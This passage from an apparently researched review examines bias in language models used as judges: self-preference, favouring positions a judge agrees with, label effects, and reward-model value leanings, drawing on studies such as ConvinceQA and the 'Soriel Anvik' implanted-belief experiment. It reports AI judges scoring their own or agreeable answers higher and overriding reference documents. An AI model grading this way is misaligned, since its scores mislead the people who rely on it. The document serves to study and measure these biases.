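The researchers repeated the test with computer programs, where it is easier to change style without changing content. Another model restructured the judge's own faulty program, and the researchers discarded any version that gave different outputs on the test cases. They used two Llama judges and six rival models. In eight of the twelve combinations the judge became more likely to choose the rival's correct program, and in the other four nothing changed. Moral essays can't be run on test cases to check whether a rewrite has changed their content.

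### When the judge rewrites its rival's answer

If changing the style a little reduces self-preference, removing the difference in style should reduce it more. Mahbub and Feng tested this by asking each judge to paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers would be in the judge's own style.

Instead, judges became better at telling which answer was originally theirs, and they chose their own wrong answers more often. Mahbub and Feng conclude that, once style is removed, a judge picks the answer it agrees with, which they call "shared belief". In this report's terms, that is an agreement effect, although the agreement is about what happened in a story.

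The improvement in recognition supports part of this account, since a judge can still guess which of two texts in the same style is its own by picking the option it would have chosen. But this also weakens the earlier evidence for self-recognition. If a judge answers both "which is yours?" and "which is correct?" by picking the option it agrees with, the two answers will be correlated even if it never recognises its own writing.

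The increase in self-preference is harder to explain. Suppose that familiar style adds 10 percentage points to the rate at which a judge picks its own wrong answer, and agreement adds 20. Removing the style should leave only the 20 points from agreement. Agreement can explain why some preference remains, but the preference should still shrink.

The preference could have grown in at least two ways. First, some rivals may have written in a style the judge preferred to its own. Paraphrasing would have removed that advantage, leaving the judge to choose the option it agreed with. Second, the paraphrase may have made the rival's answer worse. The judge was restating an argument for a conclusion it had not reached, so it might have left out the decisive detail from the story or made a firm claim sound doubtful. The weaker models might also have paraphrased badly whether or not they agreed with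 the answer.

The quality checks do not show whether paraphrasing made the answers worse, because the human raters compared answers before and after the synonym swap but did not assess the paraphrases. The judge also paraphrased only the rival's answer, so any loss of quality from paraphrasing affected only the rival. Mahbub and Feng acknowledge that they did not explore altering both answers.

A fairer version would use a third model to paraphrase both answers. If judges then favoured their own wrong answers less than they did at the start, the increase probably came from how they had handled the rival's text. If the preference stayed just as strong, the judges' agreement with those answers would be a better explanation. *Beyond the Surface* ran a test of this kind, using DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite the answers, and the average bias fell. However, it used open-ended requests and a different measure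 of bias, so the choice of paraphraser may not explain the different result.

A third model would not be neutral on every question either. If it also favours helping the stranger, it might weaken the essay for keeping the promise while paraphrasing it, just as the judge would. A tester could use two paraphrasers with opposite positions and see whether the results agree. People, or models that wrote neither essay, could then compare each paraphrase with its original and look for missing or altered steps in the argument.

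### Exchanging the arguments

Mahbub and Feng also tested style against agreement. The judge wrote a reason for the option its rival had chosen, and the rival wrote one for the judge's option. The judge then chose between its original option, defended in the rival's words, and the rival's option, defended in its own words. A judge that chose by position alone would keep its original option, and one that chose by style alone would switch.

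The three stronger models, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3, became more likely to choose the rival's option when they themselves had written the reason for it. This counts against the idea that agreement matters most once a judge has taken a position, because their own writing could make them switch from the option they had chosen. They still kept their original option in most cases. The two weaker models instead became more likely to keep their own wrong option when the rival argued for it.

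Mahbub and Feng take the first result as evidence that stronger models recognise and prefer their own writing, and attribute the second to shared belief. Both results could also arise if every judge preferred the better-argued answer. Stronger models probably write more convincing reasons on average, so a strong judge would prefer its own text and a weak judge would prefer its rival's. The strong judge also had an advantage because the rival's option was correct in these cases. After the exchange, the judge was therefore arguing for an answer that the story supported, while the rival had to defend a mistake.

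Judges that wrote neither answer could help separate these explanations. If they moved towards the stronger model's text as much as the stronger judges did, quality would be enough to explain the results. If the stronger judges moved further, their authorship or style would have to play some part.

### From a reading of a story to a moral view

A "belief" in these experiments is an interpretation of a story. A judge that misread a passage when answering the question may misread it the same way when comparing the answers. It would then pick its own wrong answer because it repeated the mistake, and it would just as readily pick another model's answer with the same mistake.

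Roytburg and colleagues applied their baseline for uncertainty to the same task. Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 33.5% chance of winning on average, 7.6 percentage points less than it gave other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5 7B gave its own wrong answers a 30.0% chance, 6.5 points less than it gave the others. Only Llama 4 Scout, the largest of the three, still favoured its own wrong answers, giving them a 35.3% chance, 6.5 points more than the others.

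Most of what looks like self-preference on these questions therefore extends to wrong answers by other models. Simple uncertainty could explain this, but so could agreement, because another model may have chosen the same wrong option as the judge from the four available. Roytburg and colleagues required only that both answers be wrong. Sorting the answers by option would show whether judges favour other models' wrong answers more when they gave the same answer themselves, which would be an agreement effect that doesn't depend on authorship.

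The instruction matters too. Mahbub and Feng's prompt asked which answer was correct, and a judge can hardly decide that without relying on its own view of the story. Their results may not hold for a judge told to grade only the quality of an argument. They write that removing self-preference completely would mean separating a judge's decisions from its beliefs about what is correct, and they propose the more modest aim of stopping judges from relying too much on what they believed beforehand.

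The effect may also be larger or smaller on moral questions. A story usually contains evidence that could correct a judge's first reading, such as a sentence cited in the rival's answer, but nothing in the account of the promise and the stranger settles what the man should do. Without such evidence, a judge might hold to its position more firmly, or it might see merit in both essays and give its own position little weight.

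Paraphrasing is also riskier with moral text because word choice can be part of the position. Replacing "betray" with "disappoint" in the essay for keeping the promise makes breaking it seem less serious. Changing "he should stop" to "he may stop" turns a duty into a permission, though an editor might see only a softer tone. With such words, a paraphraser has to either leave some of the style in place or risk changing the view that the essay defends.

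One way around this is to have judges rate only material they did not write. Chae and colleagues did this by having models rate choices from a fixed pool. For a moral question, a tester could give each judge essays by other writers on both sides and see which ones it favours. The judge could not then favour its own writing, although it might still find one writer's style more familiar than another's.

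## Whether judges favour positions they agree with

Mahbub and Feng inferred an agreement effect from comparisons in which the judge had written one of the answers. Other researchers have looked for the effect in texts the judge did not write, on subjects from vaccines to moral dilemmas. If a judge scores one side of a question higher in these texts, either that side's texts are better or the judge is responding to the position itself.

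### A sentence and its negation

The largest of these studies is by Zahraei and colleagues, who ran the test about bleach and COVID-19. Their dataset, ConvinceQA, contains 27,756 arguments about 1,263 claims, with similarly structured arguments for and against. In the bleach test and others like it, each argument is a single sentence. The gap is the score for a claim's negation minus the score for the claim, on the scale from 1 to 7.

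All 15 models gave higher scores to the negations of harmful and false claims than to the claims themselves. On harmful claims, such as stereotypes about social groups, the gap under the first prompt ranged from 0.78 points for Qwen3 4B to 2.56 for Aya Expanse 8B. Tulu-3 had the largest gap, 3.42 points on misinformation, which is more than half the range of possible scores. Most of the models are small, but the large DeepSeek v3.2 had a gap of 2.51, so size alone does not seem to remove the effect.

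None of the four prompts that Zahraei and colleagues tried closed the gap on harmful claims or misinformation. Telling judges to set their own views aside widened the gap in 35–43% of conditions.

Judges often gave a sentence a high score even when their explanations described it as weak. The researchers sorted the explanations that eight models gave when they scored a bare assertion 5 or more. In 88% of these failures, the explanation described the sentence as lacking evidence but still persuasive, for example because it was generally accepted. Another 11% appealed to an unnamed scientific consensus, and 1% cited specific studies that the sentence never mentioned. The explanations may not reveal what produced the scores, but they show that these models could describe the weakness they were supposed to penalise.

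Persuasiveness is awkward to grade because people are more easily persuaded of what they already believe. Zahraei and colleagues therefore repeated the test on other tasks, using 100 false claims, 100 harmful stereotypes and seven models. In one task, judges graded the quality of well-written essays that had the same structure but opposite conclusions. In another, they scored two debaters whose speeches had the same structure, and the researchers swapped the order of the speakers to check whether it affected the scores. In a third, the researchers gave the judge an authoritative document that supported a claim and measured how often the judge ignored the document because the claim conflicted with its training.

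The table shows four models with results on every task. For harmful claims, the first three columns of figures give the gap, in points, in favour of the position the models were trained to accept. The last column gives the share of misinformation cases in which the judge overrode the document.

| Judge | Single sentences | Essays | Debates | Documents overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.86 | 3.40 | 2.22 | 90% |
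| GPT-4o mini | 1.57 | 2.76 | 2.05 | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.68 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 89% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1.83 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 19% |

The four models had similar gaps on single sentences but very different ones on essays and debates. An essay's conclusion had almost no effect on Llama's judgement, yet Llama overrode documents nearly as often as Gemma did. A judge's agreement effect on one task is therefore a poor guide to its effect on another. The wording of the request also affects the gap. OLMo's gap on debates rose from 0.36 points to 2.86 when the researchers asked it to reason explicitly before judging.

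Overriding a document can be sensible when the document is wrong, but it makes a judge unreliable if its task is to grade answers against that document. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in ordinary question answering, where judges' scores became unreliable when the reference answer conflicted with what the judge had learned.

### When the judge's position is also the true one

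On misinformation, the position a judge agrees with is also the true one, so a judge that rewards truth would produce the same scores as one that rewards agreement. Rewarding truth is a different fault from favouring one side of an open dispute. The harmful claims raise a similar difficulty, because developers train models to reject them and few people would want a judge to accept them.

Of the 1,263 claims, 442 are misinformation, 348 are harmful and 473 are subjective. The subjective claims come closest to the question of the promise and the stranger. Zahraei and colleagues report that judges show the bias across a dataset that includes them, but the gaps on their project page cover only harm and misinformation, as does the result about failed prompts.

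A gap of two or three points on whether bleach cures a disease is weak evidence of how the same judge would treat two essays on a disputed moral question. The effect could be much smaller, since the model's training data usually includes good arguments on both sides and the model may favour its own answer only slightly. It could also be just as large if training has left the model with one clearly preferred answer.

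Zahraei and colleagues used some moral statements with no agreed answer in a second dataset, RevealQA. It contains 2,947 pairs of sentences covering 81 social groups, and the two sentences in each pair differ only in the group they name. GPT-4o mini refused to compare atheists and Jews when asked directly which were more moral. When asked to rate single sentences for persuasiveness, it gave 5 to "Atheists are moral", 3 to the same sentence about Muslims and 2 to the one about Jews. The researchers treat such scores as evidence of preferences that a model will not state openly.

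Other pairs suggest that a low score does not always mean disagreement. Gemma 2 9B gave a 7 to a sentence saying that Black people should be allowed to own property, and a 1 to the same sentence about white people. Its explanation for the 1 was that the sentence perpetuated racism. The low score was probably a response to what the writer might be implying, since Gemma presumably does not oppose property rights for white people.

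The training data may be one reason. Zahraei and colleagues examined WildJailbreak, a dataset that developers use to teach models which requests to refuse. The requests to refuse include 42 claims of white superiority and none of Black superiority. A model trained on this dataset could learn to associate certain words with harmful requests, and give a low score to a harmless sentence that contains them. A moral essay might likewise lose marks because it sounds like something the model has learned to refuse, even if the model would reach the essay's conclusion when asked directly. Testers therefore cannot infer a judge's position from its scores and need to measure it separately.

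### What training does to the gap

Tulu-3's developers released versions of the model from successive stages of training, which give some indication of when judges acquire these preferences. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The last stage rewards it for answers that a program can verify as correct, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

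Most of Tulu-3's gap was present after supervised fine-tuning. DPO increased it, and the final stage changed it very little. Under the first prompt, the gap on misinformation was 2.44 points after supervised fine-tuning, 3.29 after DPO and 3.14 after the final stage. On harmful claims it was 1.97, then 2.44, then 2.38. The other prompts produced similar patterns.

Zahraei and colleagues attribute the bias to the training data rather than the method because the gap is present at all three stages. This does not follow, because the DPO stage introduced a new method and new data together, and either could have produced the increase. The versions also differ in many other ways, including how well they follow instructions. A clearer test would change one model's attitude to a single subject and leave everything else alone.

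### A person who does not exist

Zahraei and colleagues ran a test of this kind with an invented person, Dr Soriel Anvik. They wanted to know whether a belief could change a judge's scores when there was no truth for the scores to follow. The experiment had four steps:

1. They wrote two sets of biographical documents about Anvik, 1,002 that praised him and 836 that criticised him.
2. They had OLMo 3 7B rate the persuasiveness of statements and arguments about him.
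3. They trained the model on the praise and, in a separate run, on the criticism.
4. They compared the ratings before and after each kind of training.

Training on praise raised the score for "Soriel Anvik is honest" from 1 to 6 and lowered the score for a strong argument against him from 7 to 1. Training on criticism raised the score for "Soriel Anvik is a criminal" from 1 to 7 and lowered the score for "Soriel Anvik is compassionate" from 7 to 1.

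These are extreme examples, and the average changes were much smaller. Depending on the prompt, praise raised the scores of simple positive statements by about 1.2 points and lowered those of the stronger negative arguments by slightly more than 1 point. Criticism raised the scores of simple negative statements by about 1.3 points and lowered those of simple positive ones by about 1.7.

This is the strongest causal evidence that judges reward agreement. In the other tests, researchers compared claims that models already accepted or rejected, and such claims differ in many ways besides the judge's attitude to them. Here the researchers changed the judge's attitude while keeping the statements the same. Anvik does not exist, so a higher score cannot reflect better knowledge of him. A general change in scoring cannot explain the results either, because scores for positive and negative statements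 moved in opposite directions, and reversing the training reversed those directions.

The experiment also addresses a weakness of the sentence pairs. The statement that models accept was always the negated one, so a general preference for cautious denials could have produced part of the gap. After training on criticism, however, both "Soriel Anvik is a criminal" and "Soriel Anvik is not smart" rose from 1 to 7. The first contains no negation, so the model was evidently responding to more than the word "not".

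Familiarity with the wording is harder to rule out. After training on a thousand documents praising Anvik, a model will assign high probability to another sentence of praise, and Wataoka and colleagues found that most judges favour predictable text. The training was also intensive, with 40 passes through the praise and 500 through the criticism. To separate belief from familiarity, researchers could train a third copy on documents that repeat the praise but reject it. High scores from that copy for "Soriel Anvik is honest" would suggest that familiar wording explains the original result, while low scores would suggest that belief does.

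The two training runs also used different methods. The researchers trained a small set of added weights for the praise and retrained the whole model for the criticism, so the directions of the two effects are more informative than their relative sizes.

An implanted attitude to a person differs from a moral position in two ways. Whether Anvik is honest is largely a matter of fact, and the documents had settled it for the model, but people who know every fact about the promise and the stranger can still disagree about what the man should do. The documents also gave only one side, whereas the model was trained on many defences of both keeping and breaking promises. An implanted attitude might therefore affect scores more than an ordinary moral view does.

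The researchers gave the model its attitude to Anvik through training documents, and the model had not answered any questions about him before it rated sentences about him. The experiment therefore shows that what a model has learned can change how it grades, but not whether a judge gives extra credit to a position because it took that position earlier or because it recognises an essay as its own. Researchers could adapt the method by training two copies of a model towards opposite moral views.

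### When only the writer's view is known

The results so far suggest that a judge is likely to prefer arguments for its own side. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) seems to give mixed evidence, because models argued more persuasively for their own beliefs but got higher ratings for arguments against those beliefs. The researchers started with 300 questions, most of them moral dilemmas and the rest disputed questions of opinion, such as whether advanced AI threatens humanity. They put each question to o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash five times, and took a model's most frequent answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145.

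The four models debated these questions in pairs, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the winner. When both sides wrote at the same time, each model argued both positions against every other model, and Haiku saw the arguments in both orders. All four models did better when they argued the position they believed.

For each question, Carro and colleagues then directly compared arguments that a model had written for its own position with arguments the same model had written against it. GPT-5-chat judged them on relevance, clarity, use of evidence and how far they attacked the opponent, without knowing which model had written them or what position that model held. For all four models, it preferred the arguments against the model's own position.

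The researchers suggest that arguing against one's beliefs takes more effort and may produce more elaborate arguments, as research on human liars has found, but they say it is unclear whether this applies to AI systems. Arguments against the writer's belief were also more likely to attack the other side, so the judge may have been rewarding a different kind of argument.

The researchers measured the writers' beliefs but not the judges', so neither result shows whether the judges favoured positions they agreed with. If Haiku shared the debaters' beliefs, favouring positions it agreed with would make debaters more successful on the side they believed, even if they argued no better there. GPT-5-chat preferred arguments for positions the writers rejected. This would count against such a bias if GPT-5-chat shared the writers' beliefs, but would be consistent with one if it mostly disagreed with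 them.

The writers, at least, seem to have had much in common. When a dilemma set obeying the law against keeping a promise, the models consistently put the law first. If both judges would do the same, Haiku's verdicts are consistent with a judge favouring positions it agrees with, but GPT-5-chat's are not. The tasks could explain this difference. Haiku had to choose the winning side, which may lead a judge to answer the dilemma instead of assessing the arguments, while GPT-5-chat compared arguments on named qualities. Still, the essay graders in the study by Zahraei and colleagues were also supposed to judge quality, and some penalised essays heavily for their conclusions.

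Haiku's verdicts suggest a preference for particular positions. In the simultaneous debates, it gave 24 verdicts on each question, and on average 84.5% of them favoured the same side. In 24 coin tosses, the more frequent result would come up only about 58% of the time on average. The debaters' skill cannot explain this consistency, because each of them argued both sides. Carro and colleagues attribute much of it to Haiku's prior beliefs, but a position with better arguments available would also keep winning, whatever the judge believed.

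They note that a future study could measure the judges' beliefs. Asking a judge each of the 145 questions five times would take only 725 queries, plus some for the reworded versions. A tester could then sort the arguments into four groups, according to whether the writer believed the position and whether the judge did. If arguments scored higher when the judge believed the position, whether or not the writer did, that would be evidence of an agreement effect. If they scored higher when the writer believed the position, whether or not the judge did, the writer's belief would be affecting the quality of the arguments.

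A judge could agree closely with human graders and still favour its own positions. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) checked their judges on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had already rated for quality. Among the pairs on which a small Gemma 4 judge gave a consistent verdict, it chose the argument people preferred in 93.3% of those where the preference was strong and 55.0% of those where people were nearly evenly divided. These figures do not show whether the judge agreed with the arguments it chose. A judge could follow people on the easy pairs and favour its own position on the close ones, and most of its verdicts would still look sound.

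### The scorers used in training

Many developers train models with a more specialised judge called a reward model. It reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which is used as the reward. Developers usually build one by further training an existing language model on pairs of responses that people have ranked.

An early study, *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024), found that three openly available reward models all gave higher average scores to left-leaning statements than to right-leaning ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the statements in 13,855 pairs, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and in a similar style and length.

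The researchers then asked whether training for truth alone would avoid this. They trained small, medium and large language models as reward models on four sets of true and false statements, after removing the few statements with political content. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the reward model still favoured the left-leaning statements. To check whether wording linked truth with left-leaning text, the researchers trained a simple model that used only short sequences of words. Wording seemed to explain the lean in one of the four datasets but not in the others, and the researchers could not identify the cause.

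The lean varied by topic. In the regression for the three existing reward models, the general and topic-specific terms together give left-leaning statements an advantage of 1.37 on climate change and right-leaning ones an advantage of 0.13 on taxation. A single number for a scorer's politics is therefore a poor guide to how it would treat an essay on a particular issue. GPT-3.5 may also have written better statements for one side, and the researchers warn about biases in generated text of this kind.

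Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that a reward model gets some of its preferences from the language model it is built on. They examined ten leading reward models, each based on either Llama or Gemma. They had each model score every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary as a possible answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They used 54 versions of the question, half of them about the worst thing instead of the greatest.

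To interpret the scores, they used a list of 263 words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. When the question was about the best thing, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than those built on Gemma did. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

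These ten reward models had been trained in different ways, so the researchers also trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical data and settings for both. Training on about 77,000 ranked pairs narrowed the gap between the two but did not close it. Further runs with other amounts of data showed that offsetting the difference took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Even that many did not close the gap between reward models built on Qwen and those built on Llama or Gemma.

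The language models showed the same difference before any training as reward models. Llama assigned relatively higher probabilities to agency words as answers, and Gemma to communion words. A reward model thus tends to reward what the language model it was built on was already likely to write, which could look like self-preference. If a Gemma model answers "love" and a reward model built on Gemma scores it highly, the reward model seems to favour its own family, but it would give the same score to "love" from Llama or from a person. Some of the preference for related models that Awuni and colleagues measured might have a similar cause.

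Single words are very different from moral positions. Someone who thinks that love is the greatest thing could advise the man either to keep his promise to a friend or to help a stranger. But the study compares judges that started with different leanings and then received the same training, which most studies of agreement don't do.

### A lean that all judges share

If all judges lean the same way, each will score its own essay above an essay for the other side, but it will favour other models' essays for the shared position just as much. This effect comes from agreement with the position rather than self-preference.

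With judges that disagree, a tester can calculate how much of a preference is common to them and how much follows each judge's own position. Let judge A favour helping the stranger and judge C favour keeping the promise. Both score the same two essays, written by someone else. For each judge, let g be the score for the helping essay minus the score for the promise essay. Then:

Common part = (g_A + g_C) / 2

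Part that follows the judge's own position = (g_A − g_C) / 2

If A gives the essays 8 and 6, and C gives both essays 7, then g_A is 2, g_C is 0, and each part is 1 point. The common part combines the shared lean with any real difference in quality, and these scores cannot separate the two. The second part measures how much the scores change with the judge's own position, if that position affects both judges equally. This is an agreement effect and not self-preference, because neither judge wrote either essay.

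This calculation could not measure the effect of a judge's own position if both judges favoured helping. The sentence tests on harmful claims and misinformation have the same limitation, because every model's gap had the same sign. They are good evidence that judges reward positions they accept, but they cannot show that a judge with a different view would have scored differently. The Anvik experiment can test this because training gave copies of the same model opposite attitudes.

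The reward models built on Llama and Gemma shared a lean towards communion words, but only those built on Llama also had agency words among their ten highest-scoring answers about the greatest thing. On average, the top ten contained five communion words and no agency words for the models built on Gemma, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for those built on Llama.

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of which positions judges share. In the study, GPT-4o wrote pairs of answers to 24 questions, with the two answers leaning towards opposite sides of a statement from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. GPT-4o then rewrote every answer in 16 styles that differed in length, difficulty, confidence and warmth. Because both positions appeared in every style, a preference for longer or more confident text could not by itself produce an overall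 preference for one position. Four language models and two reward models then chose between the answers without any information about what the user wanted.

The six largely agreed on five of the ten survey items that define the main cultural differences between countries. For example, they favoured answers that gave God little importance and those that expressed little national pride. They differed on abortion, homosexuality and whether most people can be trusted. These topics are more useful for testing self-preference, because a judge's own view on them can differ from the common one. The abortion results need some care, however, because one of the two answers was sometimes neutral. A judge might then prefer a balanced answer to a committed one, whichever side the committed answer took.

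Judges chosen for their different political leanings can still lean the same way. The three judges in *PoliticsBench* (2026) agreed closely with one another, but they scored a deliberately balanced text as moderately left of centre.

Other work casts doubt on whether models lean consistently in one direction. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models' preferences with the answers of 60 demographic groups to American opinion surveys. Ranking the groups by how closely they matched each model produced similar orders across models, with an average correlation of 0.67, or 0.83 for groups defined by political party. The models therefore shared a lean, but it was not clearly to the left, since the groups they matched best included people from the American South and people with less formal education.

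Barmettler (2026) found in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* that a political lean can also disappear when the questions become more concrete. On a Swiss political questionnaire, 66 models tended to agree more with politicians further to the left. Nine leading models then voted on 48 real Swiss referendums, and their lean on the questionnaire did not predict their votes. Two of the nine rejected most proposals, whether progressive or conservative, which looks more like caution about change than support for a political side.

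A tester therefore cannot infer a judge's position on a question from its general politics. A judge that appears progressive on a questionnaire might still answer that the man should keep his promise. If it then preferred the opposing essay, it would be favouring a position it disagrees with. The tester has to ask each judge the exact question that the essays address, several times and in different words, and then choose judges whose answers differ.

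## Whether telling a judge "this is yours" changes the score

Researchers can test whether authorship affects a score, separately from agreement, by changing only the label that tells the judge who wrote a text. If the judge scores the same text differently when it is labelled as the judge's own and when it is labelled as another author's, neither the text's style nor the position it takes can explain the difference.

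However, a label can also affect a judge's choice through reputation, especially if it names a model. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each write blog posts on ten titles and then choose the best post for each title. Gemini chose its own posts 45.3% of the time when the posts were unlabelled and 11.3% when they were labelled correctly. When the researchers put Claude's name on Gemini's posts, Gemini chose them 51.4% of the time. Claude chose its own posts 60% of the time under its own name and 18.5% under Gemini's. The name "Claude" apparently helped a post and the name "Gemini" hurt it, so a judge that prefers text labelled with its own name may only be responding to that name's reputation.

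Some models also don't reliably recognise their own names. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, gave models a list of good and bad words and asked them to write one of two model names after each. On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o paired its own name with the good words and a rival's with the bad ones at least 90% of the time. Through the programming interface that most researchers use, it did so only 51% to 53% of the time, which is close to chance, probably because the website gives the model its name and the interface doesn't. Adding the line "You are ChatGPT" restored the preference, and when GPT-4o was told that it was Gemini, it favoured Gemini. A model that doesn't recognise its own name may not interpret a label with that name as meaning "yours".

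### Choosing sentences instead of writing them

Chae and colleagues avoided both problems by using the words "your own" instead of a name. They also removed the models' writing style from the experiment by having them choose sentences from a fixed pool instead of writing anything. The pool contained 200 story constraints, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose the 20 constraints they considered most useful for writing one story. Each model did this 30 times, for a total of 300 selections.

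The models' choices remained recognisable. A simple program guessed which model had made each selection from the five selections most similar to it, and was right 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. It identified all 30 of GPT-5.5's selections but only three of Mistral Large 3's.

In the first experiment, the same ten models scored every selection without knowing who had made it. They used a scale from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence, "dimensionality" (how much the elements depend on one another) and "tellability" (whether the story would have a point worth telling). Seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. To allow for such differences in quality, the researchers fitted this regression:

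score = β₀ + β_S · is_self + judge + selector + selection

Here is_self is 1 if the judge made the selection and 0 if another model did. The last three terms account for how severe each judge is, how good each model's selections are, and what is particular to each selection. β_S therefore measures self-preference, in points.

β_S was 0.18 with all ten judges. Two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, hardly distinguished between selections and put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores in every dimension. Without these two, β_S fell to 0.003.

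Leaving out judges because of how they scored could distort a result, so the researchers also ran an analysis that kept all ten and let self-preference vary between them. The estimate was again 0.18, but the 95% interval now ran from −0.08 to 0.44, so the data no longer showed a clear effect. The one sign of bias against a judge's own selections, which had appeared only for originality, also disappeared. The experiment found no self-preference shared by judges in general. But self-preference varied a great deal between judges, with a standard deviation of 0.41 points, so some may favour their own selections while others mark them down.

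On average, these judges did not favour their own choice of 20 constraints when they saw it again, even though they had picked those constraints as the most useful. One possible reason is that they chose for usefulness and then graded for other qualities.

### What the words "your own selection" did

For the second experiment, Chae and colleagues found 40 pairs of selections for each judge, one by the judge and one by another model, to which the judge had given nearly equal scores in the first experiment. The judge then scored each selection on its own under two labels. One called it "your own selection" and the other attributed it to "another language model". Each label was false half the time. The average scores were:

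| Who made the selection | "Your own selection" | "Another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The regression separates the label from the true source:

score = β₀ + β_L · label + β_A · actual + β_LA · (label × actual) + judge + selection

The "your own" label raised scores by 0.43 points (β_L). The effect of the judge having really made the selection was 0.02 (β_A). β_LA, which measures whether the label works differently on selections that really are the judge's own, was −0.01. Only the label's effect was statistically significant. It was larger for dimensionality (0.57) and originality (0.53) than for tellability (0.32) and coherence (0.29).

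The first experiment used no labels, so its scores provide a baseline for measuring each label's effect. Six judges gave higher scores under "your own selection" and lower ones under "another language model". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores under the first label, GPT-5.5 only lowered them under the second, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered them under both. On average across the ten judges, scores rose by about 0.15 points under "your own selection" and fell by about 0.28 under "another language model", so about two thirds of the gap comes from marking down the other model.

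That penalty may not be specific to other models' work, because judges also mark down machine-made work in general. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, asked 13 models to compare passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one anecdote in many styles, with GPT-4's versions in the same styles. The models chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with correct labels, and 64.1% when the researchers swapped the labels so that GPT-4's text appeared to be human. Chae and colleagues did not use a label that named a person, so the penalty they found could apply to another model's work or to any machine's. A general penalty for machine-made work could not explain the rise for "your own selection", since the judge is a machine too.

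The score may also have risen because the label said that the judge had made the selection earlier, as the most useful for a story. Raising the score to be consistent with that supposed choice would be closer to a commitment effect than to an authorship effect. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) provides some evidence that ownership matters to consistency. It found that a model's tendency to stick to a visible earlier answer largely vanished when the researchers attributed that answer to another model.

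Chae and colleagues repeated the label test on 90 research proposals, which the ten models had written and Claude Haiku 4.5 had rewritten in a common style. The "your own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a scale from 1 to 10. That is about 2% of the scale's range, compared with about 7% for the story selections. The label raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12, so it did not make judges more generous on every criterion. The effect may also depend on the task, because *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that stating authorship barely changed models' ratings.

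### Political texts with the judge's name on them

A selection of story constraints reflects a taste in stories, not a moral or political position. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested source labels on texts that do take such positions. They asked o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral for "the right position to hold" on 24 topics, including vaccine mandates, climate policy and the war in Gaza. Each model wrote 50 short statements per topic, 4,800 in total across the four models.

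The same four models then rated how much they agreed with each statement, from 0 to 1. They did this once with no source named and nine more times with the statement attributed to different sources, sometimes truly and sometimes falsely. The sources included each of the four models, an unnamed language model, "a person", and people from China, France and the United States. This produced 192,000 ratings.

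When no source was named, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of judge and writer. Naming a source usually lowered it. Three of the four judges agreed less, on average, with statements labelled as their own than with the same statements unlabelled, whether or not the label was true. The fourth, o3-mini, agreed slightly more. These averages mostly stayed above 85%.

The results differ somewhat when the comparison is with other models' names instead of with no name. On the origin of COVID-19, Mistral's agreement was 98.3% when the label named Mistral and about 95% when it named one of the other three models. Mistral also agreed more with statements under its own name on most groups of topics. DeepSeek agreed less with statements under its own name than with the same statements under other models' names on two groups of topics, media and information policy, and international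 politics.

These results seem to contradict the rise that Chae and colleagues found for "your own selection", but the two studies differ in several ways that could explain it:

- Germani and Spitale never used the word "your". Their labels gave a name and a country, such as "Mistral, a LLM from France", and they reached the models through programming interfaces. As the GPT-4o results suggest, a model in that situation may not take its own name to mean itself.
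- Agreement was already close to its maximum without a label. A label could lower a rating of 95% a long way but could raise it by only five points. The story selections scored between 4 and 5 out of 7, which left room in both directions.
- The judges rated their agreement with a statement, and nobody asked them how well it was argued. A label could change one of these without changing the other.

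The high agreement also limits what the study can show about self-preference, because few statements divided the judges. Taiwan's sovereignty was the main exception. When no source was given, DeepSeek's average agreement on that topic was 91.7% with its own statements and 56.3% with Grok's.

### When the position does not fit the author

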